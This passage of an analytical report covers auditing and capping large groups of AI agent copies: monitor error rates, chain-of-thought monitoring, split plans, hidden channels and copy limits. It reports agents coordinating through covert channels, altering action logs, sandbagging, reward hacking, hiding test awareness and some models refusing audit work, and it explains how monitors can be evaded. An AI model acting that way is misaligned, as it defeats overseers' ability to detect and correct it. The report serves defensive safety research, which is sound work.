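These are the chances of seeing a harmful message, not of recognising it. A reader may not be able to tell in ten seconds what a message refers to.

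The developer could instead choose 1% of the copies and read everything they send. If 100 harmful messages all come from five copies, the chance of choosing at least one of the five is only about 5%. But if the developer chooses one, they will see about 20 harmful messages in context, which makes the problem much easier to recognise.

Models can read all the messages. If the average Navier–Stokes message had 200 tokens, they would total 540 million tokens. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in all, so auditing everything they wrote would mean reading about 240 times as much.

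The extra reading matters because copies may use a channel the developer doesn't know about. Agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote many of their messages as the names of folders in a service for installing software. A monitor attached to OpenAI's official messaging tool would have caught none of them. A monitor of the agents' reasoning would have had a good chance of catching them, since one agent that came across these messages wrote, "We've found other agents!"

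### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that wrongly flags only one harmless message in a thousand would raise 2,700 false alarms in the Navier–Stokes run, or about 31 an hour. If each took ten minutes to investigate, five people would have to be on duty at all times. Suppose the run also contained 100 harmful messages and the monitor caught 80. Only one alarm in 35 would be real, and staff who had dismissed the previous 34 might dismiss that one too.

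False alarms also stop useful work if the developer pauses copies while it investigates. Pausing all 10,000 agents for half an hour after each alarm would leave them about two minutes of work between pauses. Pausing only the sender would keep only about 15 of them idle at any time, but any accomplices could carry on. Pausing everyone is much more practical in smaller groups. In a separate group of 100 agents, each sending messages at the same rate, a false alarm would come about every three hours, and pausing the whole group each time would take up only about 13% of its working time.

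Current models raise more false alarms than this when they look for subtle misconduct. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, gave five models agent transcripts that people had already checked for misbehaviour. With the alarm set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Catching more cases meant more false alarms. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts.

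Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are sandbagging. The monitor would flag 80 of them and 495 of the others, so about one in seven flagged agents would be sandbagging. People could probably check all 575 transcripts, but not quickly.

Hall and Thompson conclude that such monitors are poorly suited to catching every case but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If a monitor catches a share *T* of the guilty agents and wrongly flags a share *F* of the innocent ones, and it flags a share *f* of all agents, the guilty share is

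(*f* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

In the example, *f* is 5.75%, *T* is 80% and *F* is 5%, which correctly gives 1%. But if *F* were really 5.5%, the same number of flags would mean only a third of 1% were guilty. A developer therefore has to measure its monitor's error rates very accurately before using this method for rare misconduct.

### What one investigation cost

The best-documented audit of a whole group of agents took place after the Hugging Face attack, when the harm was already done. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. That is about $300 per transcript, including the work on the board. At that rate, examining 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million.

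Computing power was also a bottleneck. Hall and Thompson report that OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. At the highest limit, reading the Navier–Stokes agents' output once would take about five and a half hours. Even the original limit could have kept up with those agents, which wrote about 25 million tokens a minute on average. But a monitor often has to reread earlier material to understand a new message, so monitoring takes more computing power than a single pass.

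Understanding the group took longer than reading its output. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually the main coordinator's. Their automated classifier also had trouble distinguishing attempts to fool the grader from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories. An auditor with an hour to respond will probably make more mistakes like these.

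The records weren't entirely reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had made the record of an action differ from what it actually did. All the cases they saw were small. Still, an auditor needs a second record that the copies can't alter, such as a network log, to check the first against.

### Would monitoring have prevented the attack?

OpenAI claims that current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It bases this on a test of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a model checks the agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company already had such monitors in July and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack.

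The result may be too optimistic. When OpenAI studied the incident, it made its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour it had just discovered. If the monitors in the test had the same improvements, they were already tuned to catch that behaviour and might have missed a different kind of misconduct. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and after the alert in June OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue.

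The test is still good evidence that wider monitoring would have helped, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. By late August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable, the rule also covers ordinary internal work with tools. OpenAI is building a system to end evaluations automatically if staff don't answer an alert, and wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown without any human action.

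In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) confirmed that the company monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. Activation probes first look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations. A reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation follow before people respond. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that three weeks of testing revealed new weaknesses in an earlier version of the monitoring, which OpenAI used up to 21 July.

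Layers reduce the number of false alarms that reach people, but each one can also discard a real alarm. The figures below are invented, for a run of 2.7 million messages of which 100 are harmful:

| Stage | Harmless messages still under suspicion | Harmful messages still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| After a quick check of everything | 27,000 | 95 |
| After a closer reading | 1,350 | 86 |
| After an automated investigation | 135 | 77 |

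Staff would examine about 200 cases instead of 27,000, and more than a third of those would involve harmful messages. But the whole system catches 77% of the harmful messages, while the quick check alone catches 95%. To know how well its monitoring works, a developer therefore has to measure how many planted cases reach a person rather than how many the first layer flags.

### Plans made of harmless parts

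An audit that judges each message separately can miss a plan that no single message reveals. Suppose several copies are developing a test for hidden goals. One suggests removing questions that give inconsistent results. Another lists such questions, which are the ones a deceptive model would fail. A third raises the alarm threshold to reduce false positives. Each message is a normal part of research, but the finished test can't catch a deceptive model.

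This has already happened outside research. Anderson describes a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude split the work into innocent-looking tasks for other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the tasks as parts of an attack. Anderson also cites research in which monitoring each agent separately failed against plans of this kind, and knows of no current method that monitors agents any other way.

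Splitting a plan into parts can make it much harder to detect. For example, if a monitor would recognise a complete plan 80% of the time but flags each of its five parts independently only 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of flagging at least one part.

Comparing every message with every other isn't practical, because 2.7 million messages form about 3.6 trillion pairs. The developer needs a way to decide which messages to audit together. In the example, it could give one auditor every message and code change that affects the test, whoever sent them. This would work well for research with a definite product, such as a test or a training method, but less well when a plan involves several projects that seem unrelated.

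### Monitors that share the copies' mistakes

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) states that monitors are often built from the developer's own internal models. A monitor that runs on the same model as the copies may miss their mistakes because it is prone to the same ones. Adding another monitor of the same kind doesn't help much. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful messages and their errors are independent, only 4% of harmful messages get past both. If they respond identically 90% of the time and independently otherwise, about 18% get past both.

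Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, preferably from a different family. He says using a different model is already common, but using a different family isn't. To use a different family, a laboratory might have to send its most sensitive research to a competitor's model or rely on a weaker model that it can run itself.

A monitor can also adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it is reading. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often did this uncritically. Since GPT-5.6 Sol agents had taken part in the attack, the model was partly reviewing copies of itself. But the investigators didn't compare it with an unrelated model, so the cause might instead be that long transcripts are persuasive.

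### Messages that people can't read

Copies have reasons to write messages that are hard for people to follow. Anderson notes that training agents to work together within limits on tokens and turns rewards short messages, which may be less clear. Zarov and colleagues describe "telegraphic reasoning" in Avalon-M1, which they trained against a deadline. The message board in the Hugging Face incident also contained clipped notes, such as "PAPER SAYS FLAG CAPTURE NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT", which referred to the agents' mistaken belief that a correct answer wouldn't be enough. A reader who knew the test could work this out, but it would probably take more than ten seconds.

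*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, provides some evidence that brevity makes monitoring harder, because monitors tended to score higher when agents wrote longer reasoning. A monitor's score is the share of misconduct it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. Random guessing scores 0.25, while a monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76. The study measured reasoning, not messages between agents, but its results fit Hobson's objection that tight limits on messages can make them harder to read.

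Copies might also stop using language to communicate. A model calculates with long lists of numbers and turns the results into words one token at a time. Copies of the same model could send each other the numbers directly, since they would represent information the same way. People couldn't read these messages, and a text-based monitor couldn't check them.

If exchanging numbers directly only replaces existing conversation, it can save no more than the time copies already spend on coordination. In Avalon-M1's largest groups, that was about 30% of working time. Eliminating it would give the copies 100 hours for their tasks instead of 70, about 1.4 times as much. The gain could be larger if the numbers conveyed ideas that are lost in words. A developer that requires all messages to be in plain language gives up this gain, which may be a reasonable tradeoff for being able to audit them.

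Schulz (2025) distinguishes this kind of non-verbal reasoning, often called "neuralese", from written reasoning whose meaning is no longer clear. The writing may drift from ordinary language, contain a hidden code, or follow concepts that people don't understand. To argue that a model is safe, Schulz proposes that the developer first show that the model isn't dangerous without its written reasoning, then show that a monitor can detect any danger the reasoning makes possible. A developer could make a similar argument for a group of copies by testing it with all channels closed, then opening them and testing whether an audit catches dangerous plans. The argument would fail if the copies had a channel the developer had missed.

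*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) explains that auditing reasoning currently works partly because models need to write down their thinking to solve hard problems. Models have also been bad at leaving information out, even when told to. Both conditions are weakening. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, warns in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

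OpenAI has tried to protect this kind of monitoring by rewarding models for their results without rewarding or punishing their reasoning, so training gives them no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki gives three reasons this is becoming less effective. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

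Groups have a particular problem when reasoning and messages mix. A developer who audits messages and trains the copies not to send bad ones may also teach them to keep the same thoughts out of their reasoning. Anderson warns that adding a grader to punish bad behaviour can make models hide it better if the behaviour still earns a reward. Using an audit only to stop a run creates less pressure to hide bad behaviour than using it in training. Copies that exchange few messages may also keep their reasoning more separate from text that the developer has to supervise, though nobody has tested whether this keeps the reasoning easier to read.

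The same problem makes improvements hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour probably explains part of the difference, since other tests also found Astra more likely to stay within its limits. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that Astra also has more control over what appears in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests. Fewer flags could therefore mean less misconduct, less visible misconduct or both.

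Pachocki doesn't think these problems are insurmountable and hopes to monitor a model's internal calculations as well as its written reasoning. Monitors of internal calculations might also be able to read messages that copies exchange as numbers. But Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring.

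## How could a limit be set, enforced and raised?

A developer that doesn't fully trust its monitoring can limit the size of the group it has to monitor. But it first has to decide what to count, and every unit leaves something out:

| What the limit counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Copies running at once | How fast they work, and what they inherit from earlier copies |
| Copies in one group | The number of groups, and any channel the developer hasn't found |
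| Tokens per day | Who is in contact with whom, and how good the model is |
| Messages per copy | The length of each message, the number of readers, and shared files |
| Notes passed to later copies | Everything that copies tell each other while they run |

Speed makes the biggest difference to a cap on copies. If *N* copies each write *v* tokens a second, they produce 86,400*Nv* tokens a day, so ten copies at 500 tokens a second write as much as a hundred at 50. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, assumes 1,000 tokens a second per agent and estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens a day. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run averaged about 41 tokens a second each, so the same number at Lermen's speed would write about 24 times as much.

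Faster copies have a further advantage on work that must be done in order. If a tenth of a job must run in sequence, then by Amdahl's law a hundred ordinary copies would finish it about 9 times as fast as one ordinary copy, while ten copies that each run ten times as fast would finish it about 53 times as fast. A cap of 50 copies would rule out the hundred slower copies and allow the ten faster ones.

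A limit on tokens covers the number of copies and their speed together. But copies could use up a daily budget in one hour if 24 times as many ran at once, so a developer that needs an hour to respond to an alarm should set an hourly budget instead. The budget should also cover the computing power that copies use for experiments.

Stored notes need their own limit because they can undo a cap on copies. If 100 copies run at a time, each for one day, and their notes stay readable for ten days, a copy can draw on the work of 1,000 others, though those 1,000 can't all act at once. Deleting notes after two days would cut that number to 200, but copies would repeat more work.

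Limiting the number of messages per copy achieves little by itself, because a copy can write longer messages or post one that all the others read. A practical limit would cap the token rate, the group size and the age of notes.

### Three ways to spend the same budget

Suppose a laboratory can afford a billion tokens a day, enough for 1,000 copies to write a million each. It could put all 1,000 in one group, split them into ten sealed groups of 100 that exchange findings only with a person's approval, or isolate every copy. To compare these choices, assume that:

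- There are 1,000 worthwhile experiments, and a copy that spends all day on the task finishes one.
- Copies in a group spend 30% of their time coordinating, as Avalon-M1's largest groups did, and never repeat an experiment within the group.
- A bad idea has an *R* of 2 in any group, so it reaches about 80% of the copies if it takes hold.
- Each copy in a group sends 74 messages a day, the rate in the Navier–Stokes run, and a person reads one in ten seconds.
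- Each sealed group asks to share 2,500 words a day with the others, and each isolated copy writes a 500-word report. People read these at 250 words a minute, the speed Lermen uses.

| Result after one day | One group of 1,000 | Ten sealed groups of 100 | 1,000 isolated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different experiments finished, if staff assign them all | 700 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Different experiments finished, if copies choose at random | 700 | About 520 | About 630 |
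| Different experiments finished, if all copies start with the same 200 ideas | 700 | About 200 | About 200 |
| Copies with a bad idea that began in one copy | About 800 | About 80 | 1 |
| Copies with a bad idea that began in 1 copy in 20 | About 810 | About 800 | 50 |
| Hours of human reading | About 200 | Under 2, for the exchange alone | About 33 |
| Copies that can plan together | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

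When copies choose at random, each sealed group finishes 70 of the 1,000 experiments. The chance that all ten groups skip a particular experiment is 0.93¹⁰, or 48%. For 1,000 isolated copies, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If all the copies have the same first ideas, only those in the single group can see that all of those ideas are taken and move on to something else.

The best choice for throughput depends on whether somebody has divided the work among the copies. Sealed groups could recover most of their lost throughput by exchanging a list of planned experiments, which is short enough for a person to check. Isolated copies do best if staff can list every experiment in advance. They fall behind when each day's experiments depend on the previous day's results, unless staff pass those results on each night.

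The figure of under two hours for the sealed groups excludes the messages inside them, which would take as long to read as those in the single group. The laboratory would have to trust models to read the messages inside the groups. A person who approves a mistaken report could also spread the mistake to all ten groups at once.

Sealing the groups protects against a plan that needs 500 copies but not against one that needs 50. It also doesn't reduce the number of copies that might try to escape on their own, so the risk of a lone escape is the same in all three arrangements.

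On these assumptions, sealed groups suit research that staff can divide into broad areas but not into individual experiments. One large group is hard to justify unless nobody can divide the work at all, or the research is so urgent that the laboratory will accept the extra risk.

### Counting copies at the server

A laboratory can enforce a limit at its inference servers, the machines that hold the model's weights and calculate each new token. Every copy has to use these servers, including copies that other copies started. But a server receives only requests to continue a piece of text, so ten requests could come from one copy or from ten.

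The scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run, could give each session a signed ticket naming its group and the session that started it. The servers would refuse any request without a ticket. Any copies a session starts would draw on its group's quota, so a group couldn't exceed its quota by launching more copies.

File permissions can then keep the groups apart. Each group would have its own storage, its own software-installation service and read-only access to a common library. Copies have found channels that their developers didn't intend, so staff could test the separation by planting a unique phrase in one group's files and searching for it in the other groups' records.

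Copies could get around the servers by running a model on hardware meant for experiments. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an unauthorized internal deployment, and recommends limits on the computing power for each experiment and tools to detect unapproved training runs. Unauthorized deployments are harder to police in alignment research than in mathematics, because copies that study models have good reasons to train and run them.

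Clymer and colleagues also say that these tools must withstand the agents' deliberate attempts to get around them, unless strong evidence shows that the agents are trustworthy. Copies that write a laboratory's software should therefore have no access to the code that counts them. Securing the rest of the system takes a lot of work. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

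### Limits built into the chips

Software limits depend on the laboratory's honesty as well as its security. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes controls in the chips themselves, which an outside authority could set:

- An allow-list names the other chips that a chip may connect to, which limits the size of a cluster.
- Metering lets a chip do a fixed amount of work before it needs a new licence, so the authority can stop a model by withholding the licence.
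- A speed limit stops a model from running faster than a set rate.

Metering would suit a copy cap best, since it limits the copies' total work however the laboratory divides it. An allow-list would do less because one chip can serve many copies. Copies on separate clusters could also still exchange text through ordinary computers, since messages are tiny compared with the data that chips share during training.

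The proposed numbers are also far too high for this purpose, because they are meant to prevent superintelligence. The essay's suggested starting limit for a running AI system is 10²⁰ operations a second. A model needs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a copy that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 41 tokens a second needs about 8 × 10¹² operations a second, not counting the text it reads. The limit would allow about 12 million such copies, or 500,000 at Lermen's speed. To allow only 1,000 copies at 41 tokens a second, a laboratory would have to set its meters thousands of times lower.

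Keep the Future Human acknowledges that faster hardware and better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit, and that people would object on privacy grounds.

### Environments with guarded borders

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed plan for controlling a group as a whole. The Google DeepMind researchers think that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this a "patchwork AGI" and want developers to keep such networks inside controlled environments.

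A closed environment exchanges nothing with the outside world. In a semi-open one, the developer defines, monitors and controls every input and output. Tomašev and colleagues consider semi-open environments more practical, because agents are valuable only if they can affect something outside. But each opening is also a possible escape route, a risk they call the leakage problem.

One proposal divides the environment into compartments. An agent that runs code, for example, could call an agent with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Automatic controls would respond to warning signs, such as agents creating new agents unusually fast, one group taking over most of the computing power, or a sudden jump in test scores. The response could range from slowing one group's traffic to pausing everything except essential work. A copy cap of this sort would tighten whenever the group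 started to change quickly, rather than stay at a fixed number.

The plan relies partly on human approval, which Tomašev and colleagues admit could fail if agents submit more than people can check. In the example of ten sealed groups, people could easily read 25,000 words a day, but not if each group asked to share a hundred times as much, so the laboratory would also have to cap how much each group can ask to share.

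Much of the plan treats the group as a market, in which agents pay fees and put down deposits that they lose if they misbehave. This suits agents from different companies better than copies in one laboratory, which have no money of their own, though a laboratory could charge them in tokens. One proposed fee would make it expensive to add information that mostly repeats what is already in a shared database. That could reduce clutter on a results board, but it would also penalise a group that independently confirms a finding. Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes useful.

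### Deliberately limited agents

A developer can also limit what each member of the group can do. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that developers should build systems from agents with narrow abilities, permissions and budgets. People can then check the connections between agents, find which one caused a failure and fix it without stopping the others. They think these benefits justify having less general ability for the same computing power, but they don't claim that such systems are always better.

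In an office assistant made up of several AI agents, no single agent should be able to read private data, read untrusted web pages and also send messages to the outside world, because a malicious page could then instruct it to leak the data. Dividing these powers among three agents helps only if the agents can't freely pass instructions and data to each other, so limits on each agent must be combined with limits on the messages between them.

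Copies of one model only partly fit this proposal. A developer can restrict what each copy sees, which tools it uses and how long it runs, but a copy assigned to write code still has all the model's skill at planning and deception. Separate specialist models would be safer in this respect but probably less useful for open-ended research.

Hyland and colleagues also warn that if a coordinator needs full access to everything to direct the other agents, the developer has put a single powerful system back in charge. They suggest using several coordinators that have narrow duties and check each other, and having a person make the decisions that matter most for safety.

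### Raising the cap in stages

A developer could start with 10 copies and raise the cap to 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, each time only after the group passes tests at its current size. The tests have to examine the copies together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for tasks that the network can do but no member can do alone, and for small clusters of agents that stay in close contact. Staff could also plant a harmful proposal to see whether any copy reports it, and measure how long it takes to stop every copy, including those that other copies started.

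Testing a larger group than the developer plans to use would be safer. Before allowing 300 copies to do real research, for instance, it could run 1,000 in a closed environment. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) similarly suggests that high-risk industries might require AI agents to be tested in a closed environment first.

When a group of copies passes a test at one size, that is limited evidence that a larger group would pass. Flint and colleagues found that a habit can become almost certain once a group exceeds a critical size. A small group may also lack the copy that would start a problem. If one session in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a group of 10 will almost never include one, but a group of 1,000 probably will.

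Running the same test many times helps, but slowly. After *n* runs with no failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Twenty clean runs only show that the rate is probably below 14%. To show that it is probably below 1%, the developer would need about 300 clean runs, which would be very expensive with 1,000 copies in each.

The copies may also recognise the test. Lermen cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model. In 29% of transcripts, probes of the model's internal calculations found signs that it recognised it was being tested, but it mentioned this in only about 1%. In a group, one copy that mentions the test could alert all the others.

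Raising the limit in small steps is safer but takes longer. Going from 10 copies to 10,000 takes three tenfold steps or ten doublings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still improving their organization after four days, so a test should last at least that long. With one four-day test per step, the tenfold steps would take 12 days and the doublings would take 40.

Such tests might fit into a delay that Anthropic has just introduced. According to Gangwar, the company will wait 14 days before using a new model for research on improving later models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days would be enough for the three large steps, and 60 to 90 days would be enough for all ten doublings. A developer would have to repeat at least some of the tests for each new model.

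### One copy or the whole group?

Many existing and proposed safety thresholds apply to a model. Clymer and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, which is about "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A test that uses a single copy of the model will give the same result whether the developer then runs ten copies or 10,000.

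*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that checking whether each agent follows its rules doesn't guarantee that the agents will be safe when they delegate work and combine their abilities. Clymer and colleagues wrote that government testing in 2025 also had a gap, because the US and UK institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track those that companies used internally.

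Some proposals apply to all of a laboratory's agents together. Clymer and colleagues set a threshold at the point where losing its AI agents would reduce a laboratory's productivity more than losing half its engineers and researchers. They intend this as a deadline for having safeguards ready, not as an automatic trigger.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) measures how quickly a laboratory improves its software. If the computing power needed to train a given model used to halve every 12 months, AI that makes it halve every 4 months would reach the danger threshold of three times the old speed. Forethought recommends pausing at twice the old speed unless strong protections are in place.

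This kind of threshold takes into account the number of copies, their quality and their communication together. But it reveals a problem only after research has sped up, and it wouldn't detect a group that was colluding without working faster. A laboratory could use the threshold to set the highest allowable cap, and test the group's behaviour to decide whether the cap should be lower.

The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, ABC News reports. This is close to Forethought's warning sign, but the two measures aren't equivalent, since Forethought compares software progress with its pace in 2020–23. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee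 the agents and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help set a threshold for the whole group, though none of them is a limit on copies.

### Would a cap slow the wrong research?

A cap would slow alignment research as well as dangerous research, which is the most obvious objection to it, but Lermen's argument suggests that it would slow alignment research less than dangerous research. AI systems can improve their capabilities quickly because tests in coding and mathematics give them clear scores, but honesty and willingness to accept correction have no such score. Researchers also have to settle what some of these goals mean, and extra copies may not be able to do that.

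Amdahl's law shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of alignment research has to wait for human judgement, but only a twentieth of capability research has to run in sequence:

| Copies on each kind of research | Alignment speed-up | Capability speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 | 2.0 times | 16.8 times |

Cutting both groups from 100 copies to 10 would slow alignment research by 8% and capability research by 59%. These percentages are based on invented numbers, and alignment experiments that a computer can score would slow by more than 8%. Capping only a laboratory's alignment copies would be much worse, because it would slow safety work while the danger grew as before.

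The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a similar shift of effort. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP considers that term vague and suggests identifying the riskiest research activities, setting a threshold for each, and encouraging companies that cross it to move people and computing power into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. That way, a limit on risky research needn't slow innovation overall.

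Forethought suggests that once AI greatly speeds up research, a laboratory might use more than twice as much internal computing power on alignment copies as on capability copies. It isn't sure the two kinds of work can be cleanly separated. For example, a better method for supervising a model may also make the model more capable.

### Better models instead of more copies

A cap on copies might also miss the main source of danger, which is improvement in the models themselves. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, changing the model made a sixfold difference with the same number of agents. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, a measure of how badly they predict text after the first stage of training, has fallen over time.

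A fixed limit on computing power will get weaker over time. Lermen cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory would have to halve its limit every eight months to keep it equally strict, and after two years the limit would be an eighth of its original size.

Developers could limit the quality of models as well as the number of copies they run. Kaplan responds to a proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Laboratories would not train a model past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code and carry out research, or how many copies a company runs, so a limit on loss would address a different part of the risk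 than a cap on copies.

A laboratory could postpone its next model and compensate by running more copies of the current one, whose behaviour it knows better, for alignment research. Anthropic has done the first part by moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January. During the delay, it is moving over 100 employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

### Rivals who don't follow

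A laboratory that limits itself may lose its lead to one that doesn't. How soon depends on how much the limit costs. If it is *L* months ahead and a cap reduces its progress to a fraction *f* of its rival's, the rival catches up after

*L* / (1 − *f*)

months. With a lead of three months, a cap that slows progress by 10% would cost the laboratory its lead after 30 months, while one that halves progress would do so after six. This assumes that both keep a steady pace and that the rival doesn't steal or copy its work. A cap mild enough to cost 10% may be affordable for the limited period in which caps make sense at all.

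Amodei calls even Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, ABC News reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely, but that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

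Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He is more critical of Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to set a good example, because it also encourages other companies to race.

Forethought would let a company exceed its own speed limit if keeping to it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception makes the limit easier to accept but also easier to abandon, since each company may believe that its rivals are less careful.

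Verifiable agreements would reduce this problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the US and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development can continue safely. IFP recommends starting now to build the technology for checking compliance, including a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, so that governments can make such agreements later.

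However, inspections of large training runs may become less useful. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points to Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a tenth of the limit Keep the Future Human suggests. If dangerous models need so little computing power, more groups could train them without attracting attention. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and that its strongest ones may have used more.

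A copy cap is even harder to verify from outside, because the same chips can run a few fast copies or many slow ones. An inspector would need to see the laboratory's scheduler and server records. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access much like an employee's. With that access, they could check these records.
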